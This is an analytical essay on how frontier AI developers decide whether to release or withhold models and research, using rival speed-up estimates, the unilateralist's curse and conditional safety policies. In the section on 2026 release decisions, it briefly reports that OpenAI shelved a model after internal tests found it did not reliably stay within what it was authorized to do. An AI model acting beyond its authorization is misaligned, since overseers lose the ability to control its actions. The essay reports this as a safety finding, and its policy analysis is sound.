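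Anthropic accepted a similar risk in training frontier models. It argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers who stay far behind the frontier can't study them. But a company has to pay for those models, and selling access is an obvious way to do so. Anthropic described the result as a balancing act.

### What Anthropic had promised before Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. Its announcement, quoted in the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, said the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise to stay behind the frontier.

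The accusation rested on private conversations. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen, who had spoken with Amodei in October 2022, similarly understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research, release only its second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move first.

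Anthropic had never said in public that it would never sell the best model. *Core views on AI safety* promised care over demonstrations and publications, but didn't make that promise. The forum post, though critical of the company, also said there was no "hard public commitment". Anthropic employees remembered the matter differently, and some said that people in the company had talked about staying behind the frontier as a strategy, but never as a commitment.

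It is also debatable whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier "meaningfully". The largest version, Opus, did much better than GPT-4 on GPQA's science questions. On many other tests it was only slightly ahead of the year-old original GPT-4, and a newer version of GPT-4 beat it on some. Many users preferred Opus for programming.

Anthropic broke no public promise, but it let at least one investor believe something its later conduct didn't match. The forum post's complaint that the company should have clarified its position seems fair. A private understanding is also a poor way to prevent a race, because rivals who don't know about it have no reason to slow down.

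*Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release on different grounds. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment. With several comparable companies, investors can't tell which will win, so they divide their money and each company can expect lower profits. The post concluded that this weakens the incentive to race.

This could be true of the money available to any one company, but total spending on AI has risen enormously since 2024, while several developers have been close together at the frontier. It seems unlikely that spending would have risen even faster if one company had been far ahead. A close race can also be dangerous even when it isn't very profitable.

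By 2026, Anthropic was no longer trying to stay behind. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Amodei still worried about a race, but he now wanted developers to slow down together, which would spare Anthropic the disadvantage of holding back alone.

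### Google's restrictions on publishing

Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind OpenAI's GPT and nearly every other large language model, and published it in 2017. According to a Washington Post report excerpted on Slashdot (2023), Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. He said Google would from then on publish papers only after turning the work into products.

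Developers rarely say as directly as Dean did that their papers helped a rival. We can't tell from his remark how much time OpenAI saved, and a company that has fallen behind has a reason to attribute that to its own generosity. But it's hard to believe that OpenAI would have built GPT-3 by 2020 without the transformer.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 from Google's two main AI laboratories, had further tightened its publication rules. The newspaper had spoken with seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals before publishing and had to wait six months to publish certain papers, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation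 Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

The researchers said DeepMind withheld work for commercial reasons: it didn't want to help competitors or publish results that made its Gemini models look bad. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind sometimes blocked papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. None of these accounts gives fear of a dangerous race as a reason. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research while balancing this against its competitive interests.

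This differs from the nine-month delay of DeepMind's Gopher paper, which Cottier attributed partly to a wish to postpone wide access to a powerful model. The motive matters because it affects what a company withholds. A company worried about safety would keep efficient training methods to itself but would want others to know about flaws in its models. A company worried about its reputation might hide the flaws too. Rivals would learn little about building better models from a paper on those flaws, but customers and governments lose useful information if the company withholds it.

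A six-month delay in publication can matter, whatever the motive. In the earlier invented example, a rival needs nine months to copy a result, and immediate publication saves it 4.5 months on average. Publication after six months would save it only 1.5. Open-weight models also currently lag by about six months, so a paper delayed that long could lose much of its value to followers.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, warned in The Next Web that DeepMind's publication rules would slow research by many others besides its rivals. She doubted that DeepMind would release something as important as AlphaFold so readily again. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that more than two million researchers have used AlphaFold 2. But Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*,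 writes that the publication delay applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, so it might not cover a program like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

The restrictions may also have driven researchers away. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the final year, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

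A rule meant to keep secrets from rivals could therefore lead people who know those secrets to join the rivals. It is unclear how many left because of the rule. Zeki's researchers thought it might have made DeepMind less attractive, and one researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a career killer. But current and former employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned many other reasons, including better pay elsewhere, low morale and shares in companies about to go public.

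### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, citing the risk of misuse. The model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, so the company gave the full version only to a small group of trusted partners, Sherwood News reports. Rivals still learned from the announcement that a language model could do this. OpenAI gained almost nothing from the news, since it released the comparable GPT-5.5 within weeks, but developers further behind now had a clear target. The restriction also made the model much harder to distill, because rivals couldn't buy access to its answers. That may have slowed them down, though it wasn't the reason Anthropic gave.

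In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Within days, the Trump administration ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

Officials cited national security and described a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic played down the problem and said the same technique could work on other models, including GPT-5.5. If so, the order removed one source of risky capabilities but left similar ones available. While the order lasted, it also stopped foreign laboratories from distilling the two models, but they could still query competing models.

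OpenAI gave a different reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI was concerned about controlling the model, not about helping competitors. Rivals learned little from the news about how to build a better model, but it gave them a reason to check their own models for the same fault. This is close to what Bostrom hoped for from openness about safety, although developers would need the details of the tests to make full use of the news.

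In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

Mathematicians can use and check this work without access to the model. Rivals get evidence that a model can produce original mathematics in large quantities, and they can train on the proofs. The proofs alone probably won't help them much. The Berkeley team behind Sky-T1 needed 17,000 worked examples to train a small reasoning model, and a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts that led to it. Knowing that the approach works may help rivals more, as it seems to have done with o1.

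## How can the expected speed-up enter a decision to release or withhold?

A developer can estimate how many months each release option would save each group of rivals, decide how harmful or useful those months would be, and weigh them against the benefits of release and the drawbacks of secrecy. The inputs are guesses, so the result will be rough. The developer can still learn which guesses affect the decision, and that options that sound very different sometimes have the same effect on a rival.

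### Would others get the knowledge anyway?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, considered whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They posed two main questions about attackers:

- Would attackers get the knowledge without the publication? They might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers or read it in someone else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession".
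- Could attackers use the knowledge? They have to notice the research, understand it, and have whatever else they need, such as money or chips.

The same questions apply to defenders, along with whether a good defense exists, how many people would work on it and how hard it is to spread. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often more like the lock problem. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognizing each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing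 software flaws does.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out the wider benefits of science and the risks of a race, so a developer can't use this conclusion to decide whether to worry about rivals. Their questions about attackers do apply to rivals, though. Counterfactual possession corresponds to T, the time a rival needs to reach a result on its own, and the ability to use the knowledge corresponds to r, the time a rival needs to copy a published result. They expect publication to help most in a "Goldilocks zone", where people are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. In the formula, these are rivals with a small r and a large T.

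The questions about defenders are less useful here, since a patch can't fix a shrinking lead. However, Shevlane and Dafoe's appendix on unintended harm covers people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of safety, which describes a racing developer better than "attacker" does. The remedy in that case is to make the technology itself safer, and a developer can do some of that work before publishing.

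Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a whole line of research instead of one paper. Some people argued that GPT-2 was useless for disinformation because its text was hard to direct, but later models such as Grover and CTRL let users specify details like an article's title. Similarly, a developer that considers only how soon rivals will match its current model may overlook what those rivals could build next with the same method.

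### Comparing the options

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) distinguish release options by what a developer releases, when, and to whom. A developer can use the formula for the speed-up, max(0, T − P − r), to compare options that differ in any of these ways.

The hypothetical rival from earlier has its own project, which is equally likely to succeed in 6 months or in 18. Suppose the rival would need 4 months to match the result after a full release, but 10 months if the developer published only the result.

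| Option | P, months | r, months | Speed-up if T = 6 | Speed-up if T = 18 | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 0 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 8 months |
| Only the result, now | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 months |
| Full release after six months | 6 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 months |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing only the result and delaying the full release have the same effect on this rival, because a copy would be ready in month 10 either way. But hospitals and researchers get the weights only if the developer chooses the delayed release, and then after six months. The advantage of publishing the result is that governments and other scientists learn immediately what AI can do.

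The tie depends on the inputs. The next table varies one or two of them at a time, keeping r at 4 months for a full release.

| Invented rival | T, months | r with only the result | Full release now | Only the result | Full release after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 or 18 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Mainly lacks the idea | 6 or 18 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Lacks experienced engineers | 6 or 18 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
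| Close behind | 3 or 9 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Far behind | 30 or 42 | 10 | 32 | 26 | 26 |

Delaying everything slows a rival more than withholding the details does if the rival mainly lacks the idea, as may have been true of Google and DeepMind before GPT-3. If the rival lacks experienced engineers, withholding the details works much better than delaying everything. Either precaution removes the whole speed-up for the rival close behind, but with either one the rival far behind still gains 26 of the 32 months.

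A real developer faces several kinds of rival at once, and should estimate each separately before deciding whose speed-up matters most.

### Putting a value on the months

For each option, the developer can then calculate

value = benefits − sum over groups of (harm per month × expected speed-up).

The harm from speeding up a group is negative if the developer welcomes that group's progress. The benefits of release include revenue, public use and safety research by outsiders. Secrecy reduces these benefits, and it may also lead staff who want to publish to leave. If the benefits already include the medical tools that other companies will build on the weights, the developer shouldn't count those companies' speed-up again.

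The following table uses the first rival and invented benefits, in arbitrary units.

| Option | Benefits | Expected speed-up | Value if harm is 0.5 a month | Value if harm is 1 | Value if harm is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| Full release after six months | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Only the result | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Immediate release is best if the harm is below 0.75 a month, a delay is best between 0.75 and 1.75, and withholding everything is best above 1.75. So the developer only needs to estimate the harm well enough to tell which range it falls in. Even that is hard, because people disagree about whether speeding up other developers is harmful at all.

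Publishing only the result is never the best option here, because it speeds up the rival as much as the delayed release does but benefits users less. But if the rival lacked experienced engineers, the result alone would speed it up by one month. At a harm of 2 a month, publishing the result would then have a value of 1, the highest of the four options.

Estimates of the speed-up can be as uncertain as estimates of harm. Cottier's interval for GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind runs from one to 18 months, which is wide enough that the best choice could change from immediate release to complete secrecy. A developer should check whether its preferred option is still best at both ends of the interval. If it isn't, learning more about how far along the rival is may help more than refining the other estimates.

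### "Someone else will publish anyway"

Whittlestone and Ovadya give one reason to doubt that withholding works, which is that another group will probably develop and release a technology if people want it badly enough. They add that a delay can still matter if others use the time to build defenses. The argument that another group will release the technology anyway can also mislead when several developers use it at once.

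Suppose three developers have the same result and would publish it in months 0, 1 and 2. A rival needs 6 months to copy it after the first publication, or 18 months to reach it alone.

| Who withholds | First publication | Rival finishes | Delay to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | month 0 | month 6 | none |
| Only the first developer | month 1 | month 7 | 1 month |
| The first two | month 2 | month 8 | 2 months |
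| All three | never | month 18 | 12 months |

If the others are going to publish, the first developer can delay the rival by only one month, and the other two can't delay it at all. Each can truthfully claim that its own decision hardly matters, even though together they could delay the rival by a year.

Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think researchers should leave other people's likely publications out of the decision. They recommend asking, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question is useful for choosing a rule that several developers will follow, but it is a poor way to predict what one developer will achieve alone, because the first developer still gains only one month if nobody joins it.

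A developer can take account of both by estimating the chance, q, that both of the others will withhold if it does. Assuming for simplicity that they either both withhold or both publish, the expected delay is

12q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 11q months.

Even a 10 percent chance roughly doubles the expected delay, to 2.1 months. The response to GPT-2 showed that other developers sometimes hold back, though their restraint was fragile.

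The argument that someone else will publish anyway also depends on when they would publish, so people who make it should give a date. If the next publication were 12 months away instead of one, the first developer could on its own delay the rival by the full 12 months.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers can release the same thing, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem, the unilateralist's curse, leads to too many releases even if everyone wants what is best for the world.

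In their model, an action has a true value, V, which nobody knows. Each of N people estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose a release would be harmful, with V = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would have a 16 percent chance of wrongly releasing. The chance that at least one developer releases is about 50 percent with four developers and 82 percent with ten. The chance rises even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased toward releasing, because each additional developer makes it more likely that someone will overestimate the benefits enough to release.

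A developer that wants to release something others have chosen to withhold should treat their reluctance as evidence that its own judgement may be wrong, and demand more evidence before acting alone. In one version of the mathematical model, the possible values of a release and the errors in developers' estimates are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single developer should release if its estimate is above zero, but two should each require an estimate above 0.54 and four an estimate above 1. Developers can follow this rule without talking to each other, though each needs a rough idea of how many others face the same choice.

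Talking to other developers can also help, as it did with Leahy's copy of GPT-2. But Bostrom and colleagues note that developers may not know who else has the result, and that describing it to others may give away the information they are trying to protect.

The model fits commercial AI developers only partly. They often release AI systems for profit, so they may release one even when they correctly estimate that it will do harm, and being more modest about their estimates wouldn't change that. Their errors also aren't independent, since they read the same research and hire from the same places. If all ten made the same error, the chance of a harmful release would be 16 percent, the same as for a single developer. The actual chance is presumably between 16 and 82 percent.

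Caution also has a downside, because some good ideas need only one person willing to act on them. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history doesn't clearly support a general rule of conformity. The rule is most convincing for irreversible releases that would be very harmful if the optimist were wrong.

### Why permanent releases need more caution

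A developer can release withheld model weights later, but it can't take weights back once people have downloaded them. Waiting therefore has value if the developer may learn more in the meantime.

In a hypothetical case, releasing a model's weights has a value of +10 if the model turns out to be harmless and −6 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Releasing now therefore has an expected value of +2. If the developer could instead wait six months, find out whether the model is harmless and release it only if it is, the delay would reduce the value of releasing a harmless model from +10 to +7. Withholding a harmful model would have a value of 0, so the expected value of waiting would be +3.5. Waiting is better in this case, even though releasing now also has a positive expected value.

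This depends on the developer actually learning something. If six months of testing told it nothing, waiting would only reduce the benefits.

API access is easier to reverse than a release of weights. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026, which it couldn't have done if other people had held the weights. A developer can give users many of the benefits straight away through an API while it decides whether to release the weights. But withdrawing the API doesn't take back the answers that rivals have already collected, and they will still know that the model works.

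### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Developers must similarly decide whether their safeguards are still worth keeping if a rival is going to offer a dangerous capability without them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written policies that account for this possibility.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company handles capabilities that could cause severe harm. When it updated the framework that April, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do the following first:

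- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. This clause may change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

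Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes three commitments that depend on competitors.

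| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
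| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The table omits the case that people worried about a race fear most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

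Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the total risk depends on all developers. If one stopped to build safeguards while others continued, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

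The earlier examples of racing suggest that this is a serious argument. Conditional commitments may also be easier to keep. A developer that promises to pause whatever happens may abandon the promise once it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did before the promise required it to pause.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The main danger is that such clauses repeat the mistake in the three-developer example. If every developer may relax its safeguards because another has done so, one careless release can weaken everyone's safeguards. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

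Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is ahead has a different weakness, in that it may almost never apply. Rivals can be as close as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5 or as secretive as DeepMind was with Gopher, so a developer will rarely have clear evidence that no one is about to catch up. A single careless competitor can also prevent the second commitment from applying.

Critics of the new policy also object that the earlier pledge read as unconditional. They argue that if Anthropic had always intended it to depend on other developers, it could have written that down. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the pledge if others made no similar commitments, but many readers still took it to mean that the company would pause alone. If rivals believe an unconditional pledge, it can influence them in a way that a conditional one can't, because they know what its maker will do.

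### Coordinating instead of acting alone

A developer in the three-developer example could achieve twelve times as much by persuading the other two to withhold as by withholding alone. Dario Amodei tried to get developers to act together in a similar way in his September 2026 essay on pacing the frontier. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported the essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Nine days after the essay, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents.

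Competition law limits how far rival companies can agree to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. EU competition law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting production or technical development, though it allows exceptions when the benefits are large enough and consumers get a fair share of them. An agreement among rivals to release nothing before a certain date looks much more like an illegal restriction than a shared test for dangerous capabilities does. Companies could ask the authorities for guidance, but the legal risk gives them a reason to act separately or wait for legislation.

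On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had separately postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called this substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led another US company by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead. The research organization METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

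The real sacrifice is probably smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares, listed on November 19, rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news could explain the rise, but investors didn't think the delay was ruinous.

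Delaying a model also delays whatever rivals can learn from it. In the first comparison above, delaying the full release by six weeks would reduce the rival's expected speed-up from 8 months to about 6.5. The effect is modest, and rivals could use the time to learn from another developer's model.

Amodei argued that voluntary steps weren't enough and asked for legislation. His proposals include mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organizations, and power for the authorities to block dangerous releases. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

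A developer that withholds a model from everyone else can still use it to build the next one, which may increase its lead and bring more advanced AI closer. The waiting period would address this problem, which decisions about release can't. If only US developers had to wait, though, Chinese developers could gain up to three months on them with each major model, and Amodei puts the gap at only six to twelve months. The proposal would therefore work much better with an international agreement. Critics also worry that tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards.

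OpenAI made its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, favored limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor what a model was doing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

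Common thresholds need a common measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Laboratories split text into tokens differently, which changes the result, and a limit based on perplexity alone could have missed much of what made o1 important.

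OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time to encourage a shared measure, but it calculated the figures on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Developers could let an independent evaluator test their models on the same private text. This would make the figures easier to compare without giving rivals the text or the models. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
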